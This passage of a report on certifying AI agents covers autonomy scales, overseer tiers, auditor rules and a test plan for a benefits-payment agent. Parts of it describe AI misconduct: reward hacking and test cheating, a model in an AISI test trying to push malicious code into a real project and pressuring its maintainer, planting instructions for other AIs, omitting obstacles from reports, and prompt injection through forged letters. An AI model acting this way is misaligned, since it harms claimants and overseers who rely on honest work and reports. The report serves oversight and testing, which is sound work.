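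*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of pause. At a checkpoint, the software always stops at a set step, whatever the agent has concluded, while in an escalation the agent decides when to stop. A certifier can largely confirm a checkpoint by inspecting the software, but has to test whether an agent escalates the right cases. The benefits agents rely on escalation, since they choose the 200 claims that the overseer sees. If their flags were no better than chance, a level 4 certificate would give claimants little protection.

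### Tiers that grade something else

Other scales grade how rigorously an agent was assessed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has drafted a scheme for agents with tiers of this kind, and Tuan and Sanyal have a similar scale that runs from simulated tests to mathematical proof. A high grade means that somebody has examined the agent thoroughly, not that the agent is ready to work alone. An agent that can only add up payslips might get the highest grade because it is simple enough to prove correct.

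Tiers could also be based on the consequences of an agent's actions. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an agent may operate a person's online account, and recommend certification task by task. Permission to compare products, for example, would not authorise a payment. Requirements would be stricter for taking action than for handling information, and stricter still for actions that are irreversible, involve significant money, have legal effects or could harm other people. The user would also have to confirm high-risk actions separately. Zhang and Xu offer these rules as policy suggestions and do not derive them from their economic model, which reduces certification to a single limit on expected risk.

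*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because an error that somebody can undo is only a setback. Safin and Balta add that an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who authorises it. The agency would find a mistaken payment just as hard to recover if the overseer had approved it.

These scales are all reasonable, but their labels are easy to confuse. The number 3 alone has at least five meanings:

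| Scale | Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, autonomy | Level 3 | The agent leads and consults its user |
| Zheng and colleagues, permitted autonomy | A3 | The agent acts under supervision, with approval, reversal or other safeguards |
| Tuan and Sanyal, autonomy | L3 | The agent acts alone within its limits and reports afterwards |
| Tuan and Sanyal, rigour | V3 | A monitor checks the live agent against its safety rules |
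| Liu and colleagues, risk | Tier 3 | High risk |

The last of these comes from *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a method for classifying agents that an organisation builds for itself. The words used to describe levels are no more reliable than the numbers. Lassiter and Bent list a scale on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", whereas at Feng's level 3 the user is the consultant. On the scale in *Data Agents* (2026), a level 4 agent needs no human supervision, while Feng's level 4 still has an approver.

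If the tax authority knows only Feng's levels, it will expect an agent certified at Tuan and Sanyal's L3 to consult somebody, but the agent will act first and report later. Even scales with the same names can differ. Safin and Balta adapted Feng's levels, and their example of level 5 is an automated compliance check in which a supervisor reviews the flagged exceptions. The benefits agents work in a similar way, but they would be at level 4 under Feng's original definitions because the overseer can still refuse a payment.

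A certificate should give separate grades for independence, consequence and rigour, and name the scale for each, because a single combined grade can hide differences in risk. Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and the number of people it could harm. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 averages 1.17, which would normally put it in the low-risk tier, so they place any agent with at least one 3 in the high-risk tier. This rule is suitably cautious, but long-term memory also scores 3, so an agent that stores a caseworker's font preference is in the same tier as one that makes irreversible payments.

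### A grid for independence and harm

An agency still has to use the separate grades to decide who oversees the agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes certificates with capability tiers that determine which roles an agent may hold, but leaves matching tiers to roles for later work. The grid below illustrates how an agency might match independence and harm to three tiers of overseer. No certifier has tested it, and the boundaries are judgement calls.

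A tier 1 overseer knows the task and can correct the agent's drafts. A tier 2 overseer can also check a case against the original records and has the authority to refuse an action. A tier 3 overseer can look for patterns across cases, including those the agents did not flag, and can stop every agent in the deployment.

| User's role | Slight harm: staff can correct it before it affects anyone | Serious harm: someone loses money or a service, and repair is costly | Severe harm: many people suffer losses, or someone suffers permanent harm |
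|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or collaborator | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Consultant | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Approver | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| Observer | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | No certificate |

Developer A's agent belongs in the approver row because it prepares decisions alone and refers only some of them to a person. It can do only slight harm on its own, since nobody is paid until developer B's agent acts on its decisions, so it needs a tier 1 overseer. Developer B's agent is in the same row, but a wrong payment can leave a claimant short of rent, so the harm is serious and the overseer must be tier 2.

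### When two acceptable agents need a higher tier

Liu and colleagues would give a system of several agents the highest tier among its members. On the grid, the benefits agency would then need a tier 2 overseer. This is a sensible minimum, but it is enough only if combining the agents creates no new risk.

Each agent's grade depends partly on the other agent. Developer A's agent gets a low grade for harm because developer B's agent checks its work. Suppose developer A's agent makes errors in 5 per cent of claims that involve a recent pay change, and developer B's agent misses 5 per cent of such errors in its own tests. If the two failures were independent, one in 400 of these claims would end in a wrong payment. But both agents may rely on the same out-of-date figure, as with the unreported pay cut. Developer B's agent will then miss nearly all the errors, and almost one in 20 of these claims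 will end in a wrong payment.

Permissions can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose developer A's agent can update a claimant's bank details but cannot pay anyone, and developer B's agent can pay the account on file but cannot change it. A forged letter could lead the first agent to record a thief's bank details, and the second would then pay the thief without exceeding its permissions. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) notes that prompt injection can do more damage when untrusted content is combined with powerful tools. Here, one company's agent reads the forged letter and another company's agent makes the payment.

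*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together. The smallest example needs three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result by constructing pairs of agents that are safe alone on every input but unsafe together. Separate certificates therefore cannot guarantee that two agents are safe together, so a certifier has to assess the actual pair. Neither proof implies that pairs that are unsafe only together are common.

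This is harder to manage when several organisations are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, calls such an arrangement "federated governance". The organisations agree on rules, but none controls the whole system, and their incentives may conflict. For instance, if the agency paid developer B for each claim completed without human help, developer B would have a reason to make its agent flag fewer claims.

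Nine in ten payments never reach a human, so the pair is closer to the observer row than the approver row. For serious harm, that row requires a tier 3 overseer. But if both agents misread the same rule, they could underpay 100 people in a five-day week. The grid doesn't allow a certificate for harm that widespread without an approver.

The agency could have a person approve every payment, but at 2.4 minutes a case it would need ten overseers. Limiting how long a shared error can last would be cheaper. Staff could check 50 randomly chosen unflagged claims a day before payment. If one unflagged claim in 100 was wrong, and staff recognised every error they saw, they would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one within a five-day week (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). The checks would take two hours a day, which the current overseer does not have.

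## Choosing an independent certifier

Developer B and the benefits agency need an independent certifier to test the claims in the scope statement for developer B's agent. They should agree terms with the certifier before testing starts, because once the results are in, whoever dislikes them has a reason to dispute the terms.

### Terms to settle before testing

The applicant usually picks the certifier and pays it. Suppose a certifier charges developer B 30,000 dollars a year and expects to keep the work for five years. If it fails the agent in the first year, it may lose 120,000 dollars in later fees. The tax authority could lose a great deal from a lenient pass, but it pays nothing and has no say. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters'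 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Developer B could still pay the certifier if someone else chose it. For example, the tax authority could keep a list of certifiers it trusts and pick one at random for each assessment. A certifier could then fail the agent without risking its next job. The benefits agency would be a worse choice to make the selection, because it saves on caseworkers' wages if the agent passes. But random selection requires several competent certifiers, which may be hard to find in such a young field.

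The next step is to negotiate the certifier's access. A certifier with only a customer's access to the agent can count wrong payments but will struggle to explain them. To explain them, it needs the agent's instructions, its logs and the name of the underlying model. To look for faults the two agents share, it needs the same from developer A, which isn't the certifier's client and may regard developer B as a competitor. The benefits agency should therefore write the certifier's access into both developers' contracts. The tax records are confidential, so the certifier would have to use invented records or work inside the tax authority's systems.

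The certifier also needs the right to report what it found and what it couldn't check. If the certifier never tested the agent on an out-of-date payslip, the tax authority should know that before opening its records. Developer B can reasonably ask the certifier to remove trade secrets and personal data, but not an embarrassing error rate.

Finally, the parties should decide whether the certifier must be accredited, and for what. Accreditation to certify unrelated products, such as fire doors, does not show that a body can test agents.

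Certifying the overseer creates similar conflicts of interest. The benefits agency would probably pay the examiner, and the agency wants the overseer to pass because it can't release flagged payments without one. A company that trained the overseer should not also set the exam, because a failure would reflect badly on its course.

### Compulsory registration in California

California is the first US state to regulate who may audit AI, according to a legal overview on Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary status above registration. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

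From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering. The statute text, at CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this narrowly as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. Measuring how often developer B's agent pays the wrong amount would probably not count, unless a state law required the controls being tested. Companies could therefore keep selling many kinds of agent certificate in the state without registering.

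To register with the state's Government Operations Agency, an auditor lists the laws it audits under and any accreditations it holds, and submits a written procedure that explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. It may redact trade secrets from the procedure and must report important changes within 90 days. The law does not require the state to test the auditor's skill before registering it, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. A relying party should treat a registration number as proof of the auditor's identity and of certain legal duties, which is much less than accreditation provides.

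Those duties include independence. An auditor must refuse work if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. The auditor must not assess a system or control that it designed or operated. It also must not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

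The rules on later employment are weaker. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft of the law would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit ended. Under the final law, an auditor could sign a report on developer B and apply for a job there the next day. An auditor who hopes to work there can be tempted to write a softer report even before applying, so the tax authority might want to restore the 12-month ban by contract.

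AB 1405 is better on what an audit report must contain. The auditor has to give its results and the evidence for them, suggest remedies where appropriate, describe anything in scope that it did not assess, and disclose material gaps in its access. But the auditor gives this report to the audited company, and the law does not entitle a relying party to a copy, so the tax authority would have to make developer B hand it over.

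The auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. That could matter a great deal for benefits, because an underpaid claimant may not discover the error for years.

Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence requirements by following their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. For other auditors, the Government Operations Agency can investigate reports of misconduct, which any member of the public may submit. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem. Auditors may not punish employees who report them.

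### Voluntary state designation

SB 813 lets an AI auditor apply to become an independent verification organisation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. Applicants must demonstrate their competence and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The statute also directs the state to consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

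An independent certifier may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but no payment that depends on the result. Developer B therefore could not offer a bonus for a pass, although it could still hire a different certifier the following year.

The Government Operations Agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. A certifier that holds several developers' instructions and logs is an attractive target for thieves, a risk that is easy to overlook when choosing one. Each designated organisation must report every year on its methods and on changes to its funding that affect its independence. It can redact the report for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but must keep the redacted information for five years.

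Developers may volunteer for an audit because it could help them if they are sued. SB 813 makes an audit under an identified standard relevant, but not conclusive, to a claim that an AI system caused harm. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also hurt a developer. If a certifier had warned developer B that its agent relied on old payslips, and developer B had released the agent anyway, a claimant's lawyer would want to use the certifier's report as evidence.

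BSA, a software industry association, objects that the law favours particular methods before the field has matured. This seems overstated, because applicants propose their own methods and the state must regularly review its criteria. BSA also objects that the law may create an expectation that companies need a state-designated verifier, even where other checks suit them better. This objection is more persuasive, because if insurers and government buyers begin to ask for designated verifiers, a voluntary system could become compulsory in practice without legislators deciding that it should.

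### Order N-9-26 and the November proposals

On 18 September Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward. The dates in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) compare with those in the statutes as follows:

| Step | Date in the statute | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish requirements for verification organisations | By 1 January 2028 | By 1 May 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | By 1 January 2029 | By 1 December 2027 |
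| Start publishing registered auditors' details | From 1 January 2029 | By 1 December 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | From 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

For 13 months, then, registration will probably be voluntary for auditors, so a relying party will be able to infer very little from a missing registration number in 2028.

Newsom also asked for advice on stricter laws, including whether large frontier developers, the biggest companies training the most capable models, should have to let designated verifiers work inside their laboratories. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, proposes requiring independent testing throughout a model's development and use. California would license the verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the experts also want the state to consider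 having officials, rather than the company being tested, assign evaluations to auditors.

Another proposal is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. This would make audits more expensive, which is counterproductive if the state wants more of them. The surcharge would do less harm once audits were compulsory, but a company could still save money by buying the smallest audit the law allowed.

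It is unclear which companies the proposals would cover. Newsom's press release, as reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), describes standards for all AI companies, whereas UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, describes requirements for major developers of advanced models. Developer B would be covered under the first description but perhaps not under the second. The legislature would have to act in either case. Members could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

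### Compulsory audits in Illinois and accredited testers in Singapore

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which creates demand for auditors, whereas California has so far regulated their supply. The tax authority would still learn little about developer B from an Illinois audit if B, like most companies that sell agents, builds on another company's model. The audit would cover the company that trained the model, which has probably never worked with benefit claims.

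Singapore's tester programme is already running and, unlike California's registry, checks whether testing firms are competent. It is more useful to somebody choosing a certifier because it accredits each firm only for particular kinds of test. If developer B needs a test of whether hidden instructions in a letter can hijack its agent, it can look for a firm accredited for that kind of test. The one-year limit also makes sense, since a firm that was good at testing chatbots in 2025 may not be good at testing agents that move money.

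### AIUC-1 and the insurer behind it

A developer that doesn't want to wait for governments can buy a private certificate such as AIUC-1. The standard belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. Its controls cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An outside audit firm, such as Schellman, examines the developer's policies and records. Testers also try to make the agent leak data or do something harmful. The certificate lasts a year, with technical retests every quarter. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, was among the early holders.

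For developer B's agent, an adversarial test might include a forged tax record or a fake message from the overseer. Such a test examines the agent's behaviour, which an audit of company policies cannot do. Quarterly retests are frequent for certification, but software can change much more often. If developer B changed its agent the day after a test, the two agents could make 117,000 payments without human review before the next test (1,800 a day for 65 working days).

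Critics object that the same owner writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. A demanding standard could drive vendors away, and each new certificate may help sell a policy. The outside auditor is only a partial safeguard, because it applies the owner's standard and needs the owner's approval to work in the scheme.

An insurer that owns a certifier has some reason to be strict, because it loses money when a bad agent causes a claim. An ordinary certifier keeps its fee whatever happens afterwards. The strength of the insurer's incentive depends on the amounts involved. Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer makes 50,000 dollars a year from a customer and covers it for up to 1 million. If passing a weak agent raises the yearly chance of a full payout from 1 to 3 per cent, leniency costs the insurer an average of 20,000 dollars a year, which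 is less than it makes from the customer. With cover of 10 million dollars, the average cost is 200,000, and the insurer would do better to refuse the certificate. If another insurer carries most of the risk, the owner has less reason to be strict at either level of cover.

Insurance also works only for losses that somebody claims. If the benefits agents underpay 100 people and none of them notices, the insurer loses nothing. The insurer therefore has a much stronger reason to prevent one large theft than thousands of small underpayments, although the underpayments may do more harm. A relying party should ask how large the policy is, who would bear the loss and whether the policy covers the people the agent can hurt. In the benefits agency's case, it may well not cover them.

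### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

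President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. A company could satisfy that clause with a narrow audit of its paperwork or a team that watches a model in training. CNBC notes that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or who they would report to.

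Anthropic's first appointment, Accenture, raised a conflict of interest. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already had a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least 1 billion dollars in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic gives it something to lose from a harsh report, though it may still do honest work. AB 1405's independence rule could exclude an auditor in this position if the work were a covered audit.

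Publication was harder to agree on. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, and that by 8 October Anthropic's position had evolved in talks with some evaluators. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Two suggestions were to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over full reports.

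The dispute is difficult because the details that reveal a trade secret can also be the evidence of a risk. Suppose METR found that a particular reward in training taught a model to hide its mistakes. The company might call the reward confidential, but without knowing what it was, nobody outside the company could judge whether the finding was right. Having employees watch the evaluators would create a different problem, since staff are unlikely to speak frankly in front of a colleague who is taking notes. OpenAI also dismissed three employees around this time, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC quotes one of the two as saying that former colleagues are afraid to speak.

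On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for METR than earlier reports had suggested. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says that it can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

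Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

METR is at level 3. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at level 1 and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is reasonable to give new evaluators less access at first, but giving them less freedom to publish is harder to defend. A new evaluator has the least reputation to protect it in a dispute, and it may write a lenient first report to earn promotion to a higher level.

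OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training has encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to remove a conclusion just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

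Under its terms, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, and Apollo found no log to prove it, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report the refusal and how that limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also keeps some true reports from being published.

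In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because they do not provide employee-level access. The criticism looks fair, since OpenAI offers evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is easier to meet than Altman's pledge.

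In December 2026 embedded evaluation is still voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. If Apollo's four months began in mid-November, its two reports are unlikely before March 2027. None of this work will produce a certificate for developer B's agent, even if the agent runs on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Under California's November proposals, licensed verifiers would give state regulators their unredacted findings, even if the public version left some out. The benefits agency could use this idea now. The tax authority could also ask by contract for the certifier to give it the full report in confidence and publish a version without developer B's trade secrets.

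## Testing an AI agent for its tier

The certifier now has a scope statement for developer B's agent and access to the agent's instructions and logs. It has to find out whether the agent keeps to the statement and whether it does the work well enough for the tier developer B wants. For this it needs a copy of the agency's payment system that moves no real money, and a few thousand claims whose correct outcomes experienced caseworkers have agreed. A test plan for the agent could look like this:

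| Test | What the certifier counts | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Claims with the correct outcome | The agent pays last year's rate |
| Consistency | Claims with the correct outcome in every repeated run | It pays a claim on Monday and rejects the same claim on Tuesday |
| Authorised scope | Actions outside the scope statement | It looks up somebody who has no open claim |
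| Asking for help | Wrong decisions that it flags, and correct ones that it flags needlessly | It pays on a payslip that belongs to someone else |
| Hostile input | Attacks that succeed | It obeys an instruction hidden in a letter |
| Other developers' agents | Errors that the two agents make together | It approves developer A's mistake because both agents used the same old record |

### Task success and cheating

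Suppose the certifier gives the agent 1,000 claims and sets the pass mark at 990 correct. An agent that gets exactly 99 per cent right in the long run has only about a 58 per cent chance of passing, because it may be given more difficult claims than usual. A worse agent, right 98.5 per cent of the time, has about a 12 per cent chance. If developer B can make a trivial change and try again, the worse agent has about a 30 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The certifier should therefore limit retakes, use new claims each time and tell the tax authority how many attempts the agent needed.

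An agent can also get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A benefits agent might find the file of correct answers on the test server, or close claims without paying them because the test counts closed claims. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests models, measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Twenty-five scenarios are too few to predict how either model would handle benefit claims, but the gap is wide enough that a certifier cannot trust a score until it has checked how the agent got it.

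The certifier also has to decide how to score runs in which it catches the agent cheating. METR's time horizon for a model is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. METR has three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring cheating. In an invented example, an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 20. It scores 60 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 75 per cent if the tester leaves those runs out, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. If the pass mark is 70 per cent, the agent fails under the first rule and passes under the other two.

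A certification test should count cheating as failure, and its report should give the number of cheating runs separately. Some cases will be arguable, because an agent may take a shortcut that nobody prohibited and that a caseworker might also take.

### Consistency over repeated runs

Two agents with the same average score can be very different to work with. Suppose both get 90 per cent of test claims right. The first has a 90 per cent chance of success on every claim. The second always succeeds on nine claims in ten and always fails on the rest, which all involve self-employment. If the certifier runs each claim eight times, the first agent gets about 43 per cent of claims right in all eight runs (0.9 to the power of 8), while the second still gets 90 per cent.

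Researchers call this measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once, and the first agent would score almost 100 per cent on it. Pass@k is useful when somebody can pick the best of several drafts. The benefits agency pays each claim once, so a pass@k score advertised by a developer would be flattering and largely irrelevant.

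The second agent is easier to certify because the scope statement can exclude self-employed claimants. The first agent's errors could occur anywhere, so nobody can write an exclusion for them.

The certifier should also repeat claims with changes that ought to make no difference, such as a different date format or spelling. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It ran in shadow mode, working on real cases without its decisions taking effect. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a misconfigured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names, a fault that a test set of English names would not have revealed.

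### Staying within authorised scope

Software can block many unauthorised actions, and the certifier can check those blocks by attempting each forbidden action. It is harder to find out what the agent does with the freedom it has left. The most informative tests are probably tasks that the agent cannot complete within its limits, because they give it a reason to exceed them. For example, the certifier could remove a claimant's tax record. The agent should then flag the claim rather than estimate the claimant's wage from the records of a colleague who also has an open claim.

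In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network (AISI, 2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to put pressure on its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI reports no real-world harm. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the agent turned to the real project after its first attempts at the task failed.

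AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. The tenth was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs, but that is too few to rule out a rate of 6 per cent.

These rates would not apply to a benefits agent, even one built on Mythos 5. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse to measure their full abilities. Developer B's certifier should test the agent with its safeguards on, because that is the version the certificate covers. A shorter test with them off is worth adding to show how much the agency depends on them.

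According to Brinsa, Anthropic concluded that some failures in its own cyber tests might have been avoided if the tasks had stated what was out of scope, but it conceded that Claude gets ambiguous tasks every day. The certifier should therefore test the agent with both clear instructions and vague ones, like those a busy caseworker might write.

### Asking for help when it should

The benefits agents flag 200 claims a day, and 20 decisions a day are wrong. A good agent would put most of those 20 among the 200. The certifier therefore has to measure how many wrong decisions the agent flags and how many correct ones it flags needlessly.

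Ordinary claims are a poor test of how often an agent flags wrong decisions. In 1,000 of them there would be only about ten wrong decisions, and if the agent flagged eight, its true rate could be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. If the certifier plants 300 wrong decisions and the agent flags 240, also 80 per cent, the range narrows to about 75 to 84 per cent. The certifier has to measure needless flags in a separate run of ordinary claims, because an agent that meets an error in every third file may flag more readily than it would at work.

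The overseer's workload then limits how many correct decisions the agent can needlessly flag. If the agent flags 16 of the day's 20 wrong decisions, it can also flag 184 of the 1,980 correct ones, or about 9 per cent, before the overseer has more than 200 cases to review. If it flagged 15 per cent of the correct ones, the overseer would receive 313 cases a day and have about a minute and a half for each.

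A flag is also of little use if the agent omits the reason for it. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. The certifier can test for this by giving the agent an unreadable payslip and checking whether its report mentions the problem.

### Resistance to hostile input

The agent will eventually receive forged letters and hidden instructions. Gray Swan measured how often hidden instructions succeeded across 15 kinds of attack. They succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, UA.News reports.

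The lower figure is good, but attackers can try more than once. If each forged letter independently has a 2.3 per cent chance of working, a thief who sends 100 letters has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰). The certificate should therefore state how many attempts the testers made and whether they could learn from each failure, as a real thief would. Testing with a fixed list of attacks is cheaper, but the list goes out of date and developer B could train its agent on it.

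The attack may also take several steps. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's argument, in a paper of 13 November, that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. For example, the benefits agent could pass a test on either of two letters alone but miss an attack that uses both, in which the attacker sends a genuine-looking change of address and, a week later, asks for a payment to "the new account we discussed".

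The certifier should record what each successful attack achieved as well as how often attacks succeed, because an attack that rarely succeeds can still do a lot of damage when it does. An agent that can send payments only to the account on file, for example, limits the damage even when it obeys an attacker.

### Behaviour with other developers' agents

In the last test on the plan, the certifier runs developer B's agent together with developer A's and plants faults where one hands work to the other, such as a decision based on an old payslip or a message asking developer B's agent to skip a check. Messages from another agent deserve as much suspicion as letters. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that during AISI's July tests, one agent tried to plant malicious instructions where it judged that other AI systems might pick them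 up.

Testing every pair of versions takes a lot of work. If two developers each update their agent once a month, on different days, they create 24 new combinations a year. Engineers often avoid this by writing down what each component may assume about the others, then testing each component against those assumptions. Tuan and Sanyal point out that the classical form of this method requires a component to respond to the same message in the same way every time, which agents built on language models do not do. They suggest using probabilities instead but leave the details to future work.

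The simplest method is to add the two agents' error rates. Suppose developer A's agent breaks an assumption in at most 1 claim in 100, and developer B's agent makes an error in at most 1 claim in 100 when the assumptions hold. The pair goes wrong in at most 2 claims in 100, even if the errors are related. This limit is safe only if the list of assumptions is complete. If nobody wrote down that payslips must be recent, neither developer would test for old ones.

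### Assisted evaluation

The six tests give the certifier scores, but not a level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find the level. Their five levels run from the user as operator to the user as observer. While the agent works through the test tasks, a person or another AI stands by as the user and records every intervention. The tester also sets a pass mark, *T*.

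In the first round, the user gives no help. If the agent reaches *T* on all the main tasks, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who can approve or refuse actions, as at level 4. In later rounds the user also gives advice, then shares the work, and finally directs it. The tester stops as soon as the agent reaches *T* and assigns the level whose description matches the record of the user's help.

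Suppose *T* is 99 per cent and developer B's agent gets 980 of 1,000 claims right on its own, which is too few for level 5. In the next round it flags 100 claims, including 15 of the 20 it gets wrong. If a careful user refuses 12 of the 15 wrong payments, and each refusal counts as a success, the agent reaches 992 and gets level 4. If a less experienced user refuses only eight, it reaches 988 and has to go on to level 3. The agent's level can thus depend on who helps it, so the certifier should choose a standby user no better than the overseers the agency employs. The certifier needs a separate trial to measure how the agent performs with an actual overseer at the end of a long day.

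Feng and colleagues suggest saving money by starting at the level the tester expects, then giving the agent less help if it passes and more if it fails. A correct guess cuts the testing for a level 1 agent from five rounds to two. It saves nothing for developer B's agent, because finding level 4 takes two rounds with either method.

The method also doesn't quite fit levels that are meant to describe a design choice, because the least help an agent needs to pass depends largely on its capability. An agent that developer B designed to consult a caseworker before every payment might do just as well when the caseworker is silent, and the method would then put it at level 5. The certifier should record the help an agent asks for as well as the help it needs, because an agent that asks for more than it needs wastes people's time, and one that needs advice but asks only for approval is dangerous.

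Nobody appears to have tried assisted evaluation on a commercial agent for a certificate.

### Trust certificates based on simulated work

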